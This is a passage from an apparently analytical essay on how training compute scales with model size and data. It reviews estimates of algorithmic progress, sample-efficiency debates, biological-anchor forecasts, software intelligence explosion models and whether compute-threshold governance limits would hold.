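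One exception may be an experiment in which Kim and colleagues gave a model extra training on mathematical text. Four copies trained on 4 billion tokens, with their predictions averaged, scored 40.4% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. If each copy made four passes or fewer, the four together also used less training compute. But better settings explain part of the saving, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens kept its original settings, and reducing the batch size alone had raised the score of the 4-billion-token version from 30.6% to 34.5%.

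### The dispute over sample efficiency

All these savings are small next to the apparent gap between neural networks and people, who grow up with far less language than a model is trained on. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that models have hardly become better at learning from data in recent years. He thinks developers have mostly supplied more and better data, including work by hundreds of paid experts for each skill.

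One reply is that models are simply too small, since larger networks learn more from each token and the brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses. Patel answers that, under the Chinchilla law, even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. This follows from the condition for the best division of compute, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. An infinitely large model has no parameter penalty, so its token penalty can be as large as the two penalties of the original model together. It can therefore reach the same loss with

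(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

times less data. This is 8.6 with the published constants and 7.1 with the refitted ones, whatever the size of the original model. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 210 tokens per parameter, as is common now, the saving would be 12 or 32 times. Patel puts the human advantage at thousands to millions.

The calculation is sound, but the formula describes only one way of training. Kim and colleagues found that with strong weight decay, the loss falls much faster as models grow, so the Chinchilla exponents don't apply to every training method.

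Patel also argues that evolution doesn't give people a head start equivalent to pretraining, because the genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, is too small to hold the parameters of a large model, which take up terabytes. The genome could still specify a good learning method. He also rejects the idea that sight and hearing make up the difference in data, because people blind or deaf from birth take in much less sensory data and are no less intelligent.

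The essayist Gwern accepts that models need far more data than people, but thinks the architecture may not be the cause. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he cites narrower comparisons in which networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people do, such as when a language model learns an unfamiliar language from a book. Patel says that even trained models need huge numbers of examples to learn a new skill. Gwern and Patel may be describing different kinds of learning, because a model can use a book in its context without changing any parameters, while developers usually teach lasting skills by further training.

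In a proposal he calls speculative, Gwern suggests training extremely large models on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with very high learning rates and strong regularisation, such as weight decay. He expects such a model to do badly for most of its training, memorise little, and then abruptly begin to generalise as people do. He proposes testing this with models of several trillion parameters trained for relatively few steps.

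If he is right, data would no longer have to grow with the model, and compute would grow only linearly with model size. Patel thinks a person takes in roughly 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. One pass of a 100-trillion-parameter model over that many tokens would take 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of Chinchilla's training compute.

Existing experiments offer limited support for Gwern's proposal. With strong enough weight decay, making a model larger keeps improving its results on a small dataset, but the gains soon become small. According to the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted, going from 1.4 billion parameters to infinitely many would lower the loss on their 200 million tokens by only about 0.04 nats. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers with little data often reduce the number of parameters instead, to prevent memorisation,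 and looks for an architecture that can use more computation without adding parameters. None of this refutes Gwern, because his proposal depends on a different training regime and on much larger models. Kim and colleagues used at most seven parameters per distinct token, while a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, trained on a childhood's worth of language, would have 500,000.

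## How far the compute for a given capability has fallen, and why

Developers keep finding ways to train with less compute. Estimates from several groups range from about 1.6 to 60 times less compute each year for the same performance. Reductions this large could come from using fewer parameters and tokens, or from a method whose compute doesn't grow with the product of the two.

### Compute-equivalent gain

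Researchers express such reductions as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. Suppose an old method reaches a loss of 2.5 nats with 10²⁰ FLOP, and a method published two years later reaches it with 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The gain is 4, or a factor of 2 per year, so the compute needed halves every 12 months. A factor of 3 per year means a halving time of 7.6 months, and a factor of 10 per year means 3.6 months.

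The gain can depend on scale. If the old method needs 10²² FLOP to reach a loss of 2.2 nats and the new one needs 10²¹, the gain at that loss is 10. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to match the old method with C FLOP. In this example, f(10²⁰) is 4 and f(10²²) is 10. Most published rates assume that f is constant.

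### Image classifiers and text prediction

In 2020 Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 open-source image classifiers to see how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* converts this to a halving time of 16 months and notes that the result depends on the performance target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, but they may need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, if they can reach it at all.

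Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, show that the measured rate of progress can depend heavily on the accuracy target. When they used Hernandez and Brown's method, the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, a factor of 3 per year. For 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, a factor of about 250,000 per year. They preferred to fit a statistical model to all the results at once, which gave a halving time of about 9 months.

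Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They added time to the Chinchilla formula, so that a model from year t has the loss

L = E + A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β.

Here a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the value of each parameter and each token. Compute is 6ND, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) per year. If a and b were both 0.55, each year's methods would match the previous year's loss with 42% fewer parameters and 42% fewer tokens, which is a third of the compute.

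Ho and colleagues fitted this to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using published results on standard text collections. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling all the versions they tried gave 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. A halving time of 7.5 months is about a factor of 3 per year, which compounds to 22,000 over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 a naive extrapolation and say they saw no gain of even 10,000 in their data, though other writers often quote it as a measurement.

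Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. If developers with better methods also tend to choose larger or smaller training runs, the fit cannot separate the effects of methods and compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher who worked on the 2024 study accepts that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower, which, taken literally, would mean a factor of 1.13 per year instead of 3.

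### Newer estimates from benchmarks

Newer estimates mostly use benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. They then assumed that

capability = k ln(F) + b,

where F is the training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods and data.

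To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation used one recipe. k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 per year. Getting a year's improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. But the three generations gave different values of k, which implied factors of 5, 4 and 20 per year. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50.

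An even higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of an index of benchmark scores, the author selected the models that set a new low for the training compute used to reach it, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median line falls by a factor of 16 per year, and an average using the author's own weights gives a factor of 60. Considering other evidence too, the author expects the compute to fall by a factor of about 20 in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

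Each of these lines is based on only a few models. Epoch AI points out that one level gives a factor of 30,000 per year. It also notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the factor would be 5¹², or 244 million. According to a reply in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, three levels without the disputed models still give factors of 16 to 26.

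The newest estimate comes from an experiment, so it does not depend on comparing different companies' models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer recipes cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3.7, and the newer text cut it by a factor of 12.0. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15 over six years, or 1.57 per year, which is less than the factor of 44 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

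| Estimate | Performance measured | Factor per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet on images | 1.7 | none |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text | 3 | 1.4 to 130 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Benchmarks, least compute for each level | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, as a forecast |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, small models | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

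The ranges are not directly comparable, because Patel and Han's narrow range covers one standard deviation and leaves out most of the uncertainty about how well they tuned each recipe.

Summaries of this evidence also differ on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of roughly 2 to 6 per year, citing a 2024 study. Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. One of its reasons is a comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that took about the same compute to train but does much better on MMLU. That comparison implies a factor of 2 to 5 per year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that published rates differ by an order of magnitude.

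### Why the estimates differ

MIRI's estimate is for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of capability falls. Progress at the frontier is probably slower, because only developers who are catching up can train on a better model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. That is about a 33-fold reduction, but it disappears if we also count the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate for this reason.

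Better data can raise benchmark scores more than it lowers the loss on ordinary text, because developers can choose or write text that resembles the tests. If efficiency rose tenfold per year, DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two designs are not very different, and attributes much of the measured progress to data. The best argument it knows for this view is in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025). Millidge also sees signs that changes in architecture and optimisation have begun to matter more. The older estimates in *Algorithmic progress in language models* also include gains from better data.

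Patel and Han's experiment supports this view, at least for small models. So does a rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post about nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The post's guessed breakdown is a factor of 6 from hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips, and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed, together by a factor of 40 in seven years, or 1.7 per year, which is close to Patel and Han's result.

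Mixing up FLOP and dollars can also inflate estimates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods gave a gain of about 4x per year. According to the same post, some of this may be double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. If its engineers restore utilisation to 60%, they may count this as a gain of 1.5x, but each model still takes as many FLOP as before. Anyone who multiplies this gain by the growth in the company's chips counts the same improvement twice.

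The estimates also disagree partly because they include different stages of training. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, while the benchmark studies also capture some of the gains from reinforcement learning and other later training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved capability about as much as using 10 times the pretraining compute, although these models take much more compute to run.

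### A shifted line or a steeper one

A plot of reducible loss against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales, shows whether a gain depends on scale. A power law is a straight line sloping down to the right on this plot. If a new method divides the compute needed for a given loss by 4 at every scale, its line is parallel to the old one and further to the left, and the horizontal distance between them, which represents the gain, is the same everywhere. If the new method has a larger exponent, its line is steeper and crosses the old one. Above the crossing point, the gain grows with compute, and below it the old method is better.

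If the old method's reducible loss is aC^(−p) and the new method's is bC^(−q), setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1−p/q).

When p and q are equal, the exponent on compute, C, is zero, so the gain is constant. When q is twice p, the gain grows as the square root of C.

This gives a partial test of whether a method has removed the product N × D from the compute required. If data grows in proportion to model size, N and D each grow as the square root of the original compute, C = 6ND. A method that reduced compute to N + D would therefore give a gain that also grows as √C, roughly tripling with each tenfold increase in C. A gain that stays at 2 or 4 as models get larger cannot come from such a method. A growing gain could come from one, but it could also have other causes.

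The historical data do not show whether the lines have shifted or become steeper. In 2024, Ho and colleagues also fitted versions of their formula in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted held-out results about as well. For their 2025 method, they assumed that the lines are parallel because they had too little data to test this.

If the lines are not parallel, a single invention can look like years of steady progress. Suppose everyone switches to a new architecture in 2018 and changes nothing else. If its gain over the old one grows tenfold as developers scale up, an estimate based on dates will show a tenfold improvement in methods over the following years, even though nobody has improved them.

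### LSTMs against transformers

Gundlach and colleagues tested this experimentally. They started with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates a summary of what it has read.

They first measured how much compute individual improvements to the transformer save. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it then took to reach a loss of 5.3 nats. Rescaling the numbers before each block instead of after it cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Using AdamW, a refined version of gradient descent, instead of the basic method cut it by a factor of 1.67. A newer way of encoding each token's position cut it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17.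 The learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

These gains do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements at once, the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the older version. Multiplying the separate gains predicted 3.55. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the measured gain was 7.9, compared with a predicted 21.7. Testing old parts in a new network can make each improvement look more important than it was. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than in the Model T.

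They then trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text. As compute C grew, the reducible loss fell as C^−0.093 for modern transformers, C^−0.089 for transformers with the older components, and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. Improvements to the transformer since 2017 have therefore barely changed the slope, but switching from LSTMs to transformers made it clearly steeper.

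These exponents imply that cutting the reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5 nats takes about 98 times the compute with an LSTM and 27 times with a modern transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 3.6, which matches the rise in the measured gain from 7.9 at 3.4 nats to 29 at 2.5 nats.

### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The study's other gain that grows with scale comes from dividing compute better between parameters and tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this gain without running experiments. They assumed that the published Chinchilla formula is correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the earlier rule from Kaplan and colleagues.

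By their formula, Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules are almost equally good at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but Chinchilla's has a gain of 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 14 at Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³. For that last budget, Kaplan's rule would give a model of about 800 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens, which is more than ten times Chinchilla's size with less than a tenth of its data. The gain is an upper estimate of what developers saved, because many did not follow Kaplan's rule closely. Gopher, for example, was only about a third of the size the rule gives.

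### Accounting for the total

The combined gain is a factor of about 3,360 when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. Switching from LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule accounts for a factor of 352, and replacing Kaplan's rule with Chinchilla's accounts for 3.7. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from improvements that Gundlach and colleagues treat as independent of scale. It includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which they took from other studies.

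Because the factors multiply, their shares of the total have to be measured on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithm of 3,360 is about 8.1, and those of 352 and 3.7 add up to 7.2, so the two gains that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the overall gain may be only about 20-fold.

A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 works out to a factor of 2.1 per year, compared with nearly 3 in the 2024 study. It is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisation, many small improvements or an error in their exponents could explain the gap.

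The rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. If using experts always gives a twofold gain over a dense transformer, the series makes no progress relative to dense transformers, but it improves by 63% per year relative to LSTMs, entirely because its developers keep adding compute.

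### A 65,000-fold extrapolation

The total of 3,360 is extrapolated from very small models. The largest transformer has 29 million parameters, and training it on 40 tokens per parameter takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule. The budget for 2023 is 65,000 times larger, so a small error in a slope becomes a large error in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

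The exponent for transformers is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154, using different text and a different tokeniser. The difference between 0.154 and 0.093 is more than twice the difference between transformers and LSTMs. Training both architectures on the same text avoids this problem in the small experiments, but one or both lines may bend before 10²² FLOP. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and have hardly studied scaling LSTMs.

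Epoch AI, commenting on an earlier version of the study with different totals, calls the extrapolation heroic but takes the dependence on scale seriously. It adds that models improved a lot in the year before it wrote, while training compute grew little. Better data can explain that improvement, unlike gains that appear only with more compute.

Forethought thinks the study may understate how much gains depend on scale. It cites the experiments in which mixture-of-experts models reduce the compute needed by a larger factor as compute grows, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2. Using figures from the earlier version, Forethought calculates that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 7 months as training compute grew along its historical path, but only about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of that slower progress came from the switch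 from LSTMs to transformers, so the rate for later improvements alone would be much lower.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the finding as conclusive and gives an extreme model of what it could mean:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, doubling T alone gives 20,000, and doubling both gives 40,000. Better algorithms then help only developers who also have more compute.

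The result rests on models of at most 29 million parameters, which are too small to make it conclusive. Patel and Han's experiment supports part of it, because six years of better transformer recipes gave only a 3.7-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han expect some of these improvements to matter more at larger scales, where they keep training stable. They also suspect that the gain from data, which was larger, shrinks as models grow, as Mohri and colleagues found with filtering.

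### Smaller factors, same product

None of the measured gains has stopped training compute from growing with the product of parameters and tokens. Better components and data let developers reach the same performance with fewer parameters or tokens, but each token still has to pass through the model. Patel and Han count the compute of every run as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If the 22,000-fold gain were real and came equally from parameters and tokens, a model would need about 148 times fewer of each.

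A compute gain that grows with scale does not prove that training cost has stopped growing as N × D. The gain from replacing Kaplan's rule with Chinchilla's grows as about C^0.51 at large budgets, almost exactly as it would for a method that needed N + D steps. But training still costs 6ND under Chinchilla's rule, which only divides that compute differently between model size and data. The gain grows because Kaplan's rule gets worse with scale.

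Transformers improved the exponent that relates compute to accuracy. According to the fits by Gundlach and colleagues, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times the compute with an LSTM and 1,700 times with a modern transformer. But both kinds of network use nearly all their parameters on every token, so doubling the size of either along with its data still quadruples the training compute.

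Mixture-of-experts models come closest to an exception, but their training compute still grows nearly as the square of the size of the dense model whose performance they match.

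## What the answer changes in forecasts of AI

Many forecasts of AI first estimate how large a model would have to be to do some important job, and then when developers will be able to afford to train it. The second estimate requires a rule for how training compute grows with model size. Forecasters have generally multiplied model size by data size, so a training method that needs less compute than that could make their predicted dates earlier.

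### From a brain to a training budget

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known forecast of this kind. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most of her estimates assume that such a model would do about as much computation as a human brain. Her formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α.

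F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, where a subjective second is the amount of data a person takes in during one second. Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, K·P^α is the number of data points that training needs, and H is the number of subjective seconds each data point covers. H may be about a second when a model predicts the next word, but it could be years if the model learns only from the outcomes of long projects. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

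She derived the number of parameters, P, from the FLOP per second, F. Typical networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per run, and she judged from how fast people speak, read and react that 0.1 to 10 runs per second would be enough. An F of 10¹⁶ therefore gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters, and she centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴.

Under these assumptions, F is proportional to P, at about 30 FLOP per parameter, and the data grows as P^α, so training compute grows as P^(1+α). She estimates α at 0.8, so compute grows as P^1.8, close to the square of model size. Her median for training compute ranges from 10³¹ FLOP with short horizons to 10³⁸ with long ones. Even the lower figure corresponds to 10¹⁵ subjective seconds of data, or about 30 million years. For a model of this size, Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter gives 1.1 × 10³¹ FLOP, almost the same as her lower figure.

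Another of her estimates does not tie computation to the number of parameters. It assumes the model needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, roughly 7.5 × 10⁸, but as much computation as before. Each parameter then takes part in more than ten million operations per subjective second. For such a model, 6N would be a very poor estimate of the compute per data point.

The value of α affects forecasts, but less than one might expect. Chinchilla suggested that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which makes α equal to 1. In the discussion of *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (nostalgebraist, 2022), a forum post about the Chinchilla paper, Jacob Hilton calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than those of the time would take ten times more compute than the report estimated, because 100,000^0.2 is 10. He thought this would delay the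 forecast by a few years for anyone who relied on the neural-network estimates. nostalgebraist replied that the report's range for α was broad and already gave substantial weight to values of 1 and above. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* allows compute to grow between P^1.5 and P², which differ by about 300 times for the same 100,000-fold increase in size.

Chinchilla pushed this forecast later, even though it let developers reach a given loss with less compute. This is because the forecast fixes the number of parameters by comparison with the brain. Under the forecast, as nostalgebraist put it, we are always waiting for a "sufficiently expensive model", however good the cheaper ones become. A method that used less compute per token would move the forecast earlier, because it would reduce the compute needed to train a model of the fixed size.

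The exponent was not what made the forecast wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes the error mainly to the assumption that better methods would cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.3 per year. Later measurements put that factor at 3. With growth in compute itself included, effective compute was forecast to rise 3.6-fold per year but rose 10.7-fold. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude would take 22 years at the forecast rate and 12 at the actual one. Hilton's tenfold correction changes the forecast by two years at most.

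The retrospective also revisits an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. A training method whose cost did not grow with model size times data size might count as such a paradigm. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such shift had happened by 2026.

### A model with 100 trillion parameters

A model with 10¹⁴ parameters, about as many as the brain has synapses, would train on 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. It would be about 1,430 times as large as Chinchilla, which took 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. By the usual rule, compute per token grows in proportion to model size, so the larger model would need 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token. If compute per token grew only as the square root of model size, the model would need 38 times as much as Chinchilla, or 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP. In the most favourable case, compute per token would not grow at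 all.

The table compares the three totals with the largest current training run, for which Mohri and colleagues use an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also converts each gap into years, using two of the measured rates of decline in the compute needed to reach a given performance.

| Compute per token | Training FLOP | Relative to the largest run | Years at 3 times per year | Years at 6 times per year |
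|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to parameters | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 2,400 times | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Grows as the square root | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 63 times | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Fixed at Chinchilla's level | 8.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 times | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Square-root growth would save two to three years, and a fixed amount of compute per token would save four to seven. That is a lot for a single discovery, but disagreements over how large the model has to be or how long its horizon is amount to decades. These figures give only a sense of scale, because researchers measured those rates for a given performance, not for a given number of parameters, and growth in spending would close the gaps sooner.

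A dense model can't reach the two rows with the least compute, because its forward passes alone would take 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. To reach them with ordinary gradient descent, a model could use only 2.6% of its parameters for each token in the square-root case and 0.07% in the fixed case. Today's mixture-of-experts designs are close to the square-root case. With 4% of the parameters active, training would take 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, though compute would still grow quadratically if that share stayed constant. But such a model would be worse than a dense one of the same size, so a forecaster who needs the abilities of a dense model with 10¹⁴ parameters can't count the full reduction in compute.

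Data would be scarce even if training were cheaper. Filan and Sevilla estimate that the indexed web contains about 400 trillion tokens of text, a fifth of what this model needs. Cheaper training would make that shortage matter sooner, because more developers could afford to use all the available text.

### What a human lifetime shows

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, also estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, about a millionth of what training the dense 100-trillion-parameter model would take. The brain might use less compute because it does little work on each data point, or because it needs few data points.

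The figures support the second. Davidson and Houlden count one data point per second for 30 years, or about 10⁹. With 10¹⁴ synapses, 6ND is 6 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 10²⁴ FLOP they start from. By this count, the brain uses about 10 operations per synapse for each data point, compared with 6 per parameter for gradient descent. Nearly all of the millionfold difference comes from the number of data points, which is 10⁹ for the person and 2 × 10¹⁵ for the model.

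The count is rough. At ten data points per second, the brain would use 1 operation per synapse for each data point. Estimates of the brain's computing speed also usually start from the number of synapses and how often they fire. Anyone who estimates it this way assumes that work is proportional to the number of synapses, so the total can't be independent evidence that it is.

Sparse firing gives some support to the view that training cost can grow more slowly than N × D. Cotra cites figures of 0.1 to 2 activations per synapse per second, so at the low end about a tenth of synapses are active in a given second. Many mixture-of-experts models use a smaller share of their parameters. To support slower growth, the share of active synapses would also have to fall as brains get larger, and we can't tell from one species' figure whether it does.

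A network that learned as much as a person from each data point could take no more compute to train than Chinchilla did, even if training compute still grew with model size times data size. The brain is a reason to expect progress in learning from less data, but hardly a reason to expect that each data point could take much less compute.

The computation in a lifetime may not be the right thing to count, either. Cotra also estimated the computation done by all animals with neurons over evolution, with a median estimate of about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave this estimate 10% of the weight in her forecast, and gave 5% to one based on a lifetime. If evolution's contribution was a good learning method, rediscovering it might take a great deal of computation.

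### How much room there is above human learning

Davidson and Houlden go further and estimate how efficient training could ever become. They start with a future AI system that can do all the research at an AI company, and assume it takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train. That is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime, and they widen this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude. They then list ways to improve on human learning.

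| Improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Enough data for the number of synapses | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Extending the differences between people | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

Multiplied together, these gains come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 because 14 seems extreme to them and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap to human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

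The first factor is the largest and the least convincing. It comes from the Chinchilla law, under which a model with 10¹⁴ parameters should be trained on 2 × 10¹⁵ data points, so the brain is badly undertrained. By the refitted version of the law, a model with 290 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens would reach the same loss as one with 10¹⁴ parameters trained on 10⁹ tokens, with about 1/50,000 of the compute. But if the law applied to brains, that smaller model would match a person, even though it is a fifth of the size of GPT-2. Davidson and Houlden concede that the brain may follow a very different law, and they base part of their case on the simpler point that nobody lives long enough to keep learning for thousands of years. Without this factor, the total is 5 to 15 orders of magnitude, before any allowance for overlap.

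Physical constraints prevent the brain from using the same weights in several places, and each synapse can change only in response to what happens near it. Artificial networks have neither constraint, but by the same estimate they are still hundreds to a million times less efficient than people. Being free of these constraints may help only in combination with whatever the brain does better.

None of the seven factors requires compute per data point to stop growing with model size. Three of them concern data, and a better learning algorithm could need fewer data points even if training compute still grew with N × D. So an estimate of enormous room for improvement could be right whether or not compute has to grow that way.

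The estimate also concerns how much more a developer could achieve with the same compute. Davidson and Houlden say explicitly that it does not measure how far the compute needed for a fixed capability could fall. If 16 orders of magnitude were a reduction in that compute, an AI researcher could be trained with 10¹² FLOP, which an A100 performs in about three milliseconds.

They describe much of the list as guesswork and say they have little faith in the specific numbers. They also point out that the gains would far exceed any on record, the largest they cite being about a hundredfold in three years.

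Their forecast of what happens once AI does the research depends on the distance to the limit. They hold compute fixed and assume, in their median case, that doubling cumulative research effort at first yields 1.2 doublings of software quality. This return falls steadily to zero at the limit. Progress speeds up while the return is above 1, which lasts for the first sixth of the way. If the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, progress stops accelerating after one order of magnitude. If it is 16 away, progress stops accelerating after nearly three. Over the whole range of assumptions, they find a 60% chance that at least three years of progress at recent rates happen within one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten years of progress do.

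According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that such an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. If Erdil and Barnett are right, it makes little difference to this forecast whether the limit is 6 or 16 orders of magnitude away.

### Would limits on training compute still work?

Some proposals for governing AI depend on training requiring a lot of compute. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI (2026) considers an international agreement that would ban training runs above a certain number of FLOP and monitor every large cluster of AI chips. He thinks better algorithms would undermine the agreement in two ways. A developer could train a dangerous model on monitored chips without reaching the threshold, so governments would have to keep lowering it. Eventually, a developer could also train such a model on a cluster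 too small to monitor. If a single consumer GPU were enough, he expects limits on compute to become infeasible.

Barnett says that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train. For ten GPUs to do the work of 100,000 in the same time, the compute needed has to fall 10,000-fold. That takes 2.2 years if the compute needed falls by a factor of 60 per year, the top of the range he cites, and 8.4 years at a factor of 3, the bottom. At the factor of 1.57 that Patel and Han measured on small models, it takes 20 years. The evidence doesn't settle which rate is right, which anyone designing a limit would want to know.

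All three figures assume that a better method helps small training runs as much as large ones. If most gains grow with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a developer kept below the limit gets less from each new method, and the limit lasts longer. A limit could also slow the search for new methods, because some improvements appear only in large experiments. Davidson and Houlden allow for a similar effect by cutting their estimate of the returns to research from 3 to 1.7, because researchers with a fixed amount of hardware can't make the easy improvements that become available at each new scale.

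Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% success. They assume that progress in algorithms comes from compute spent on experiments, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Under this assumption, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, they estimate that AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the existing trend.

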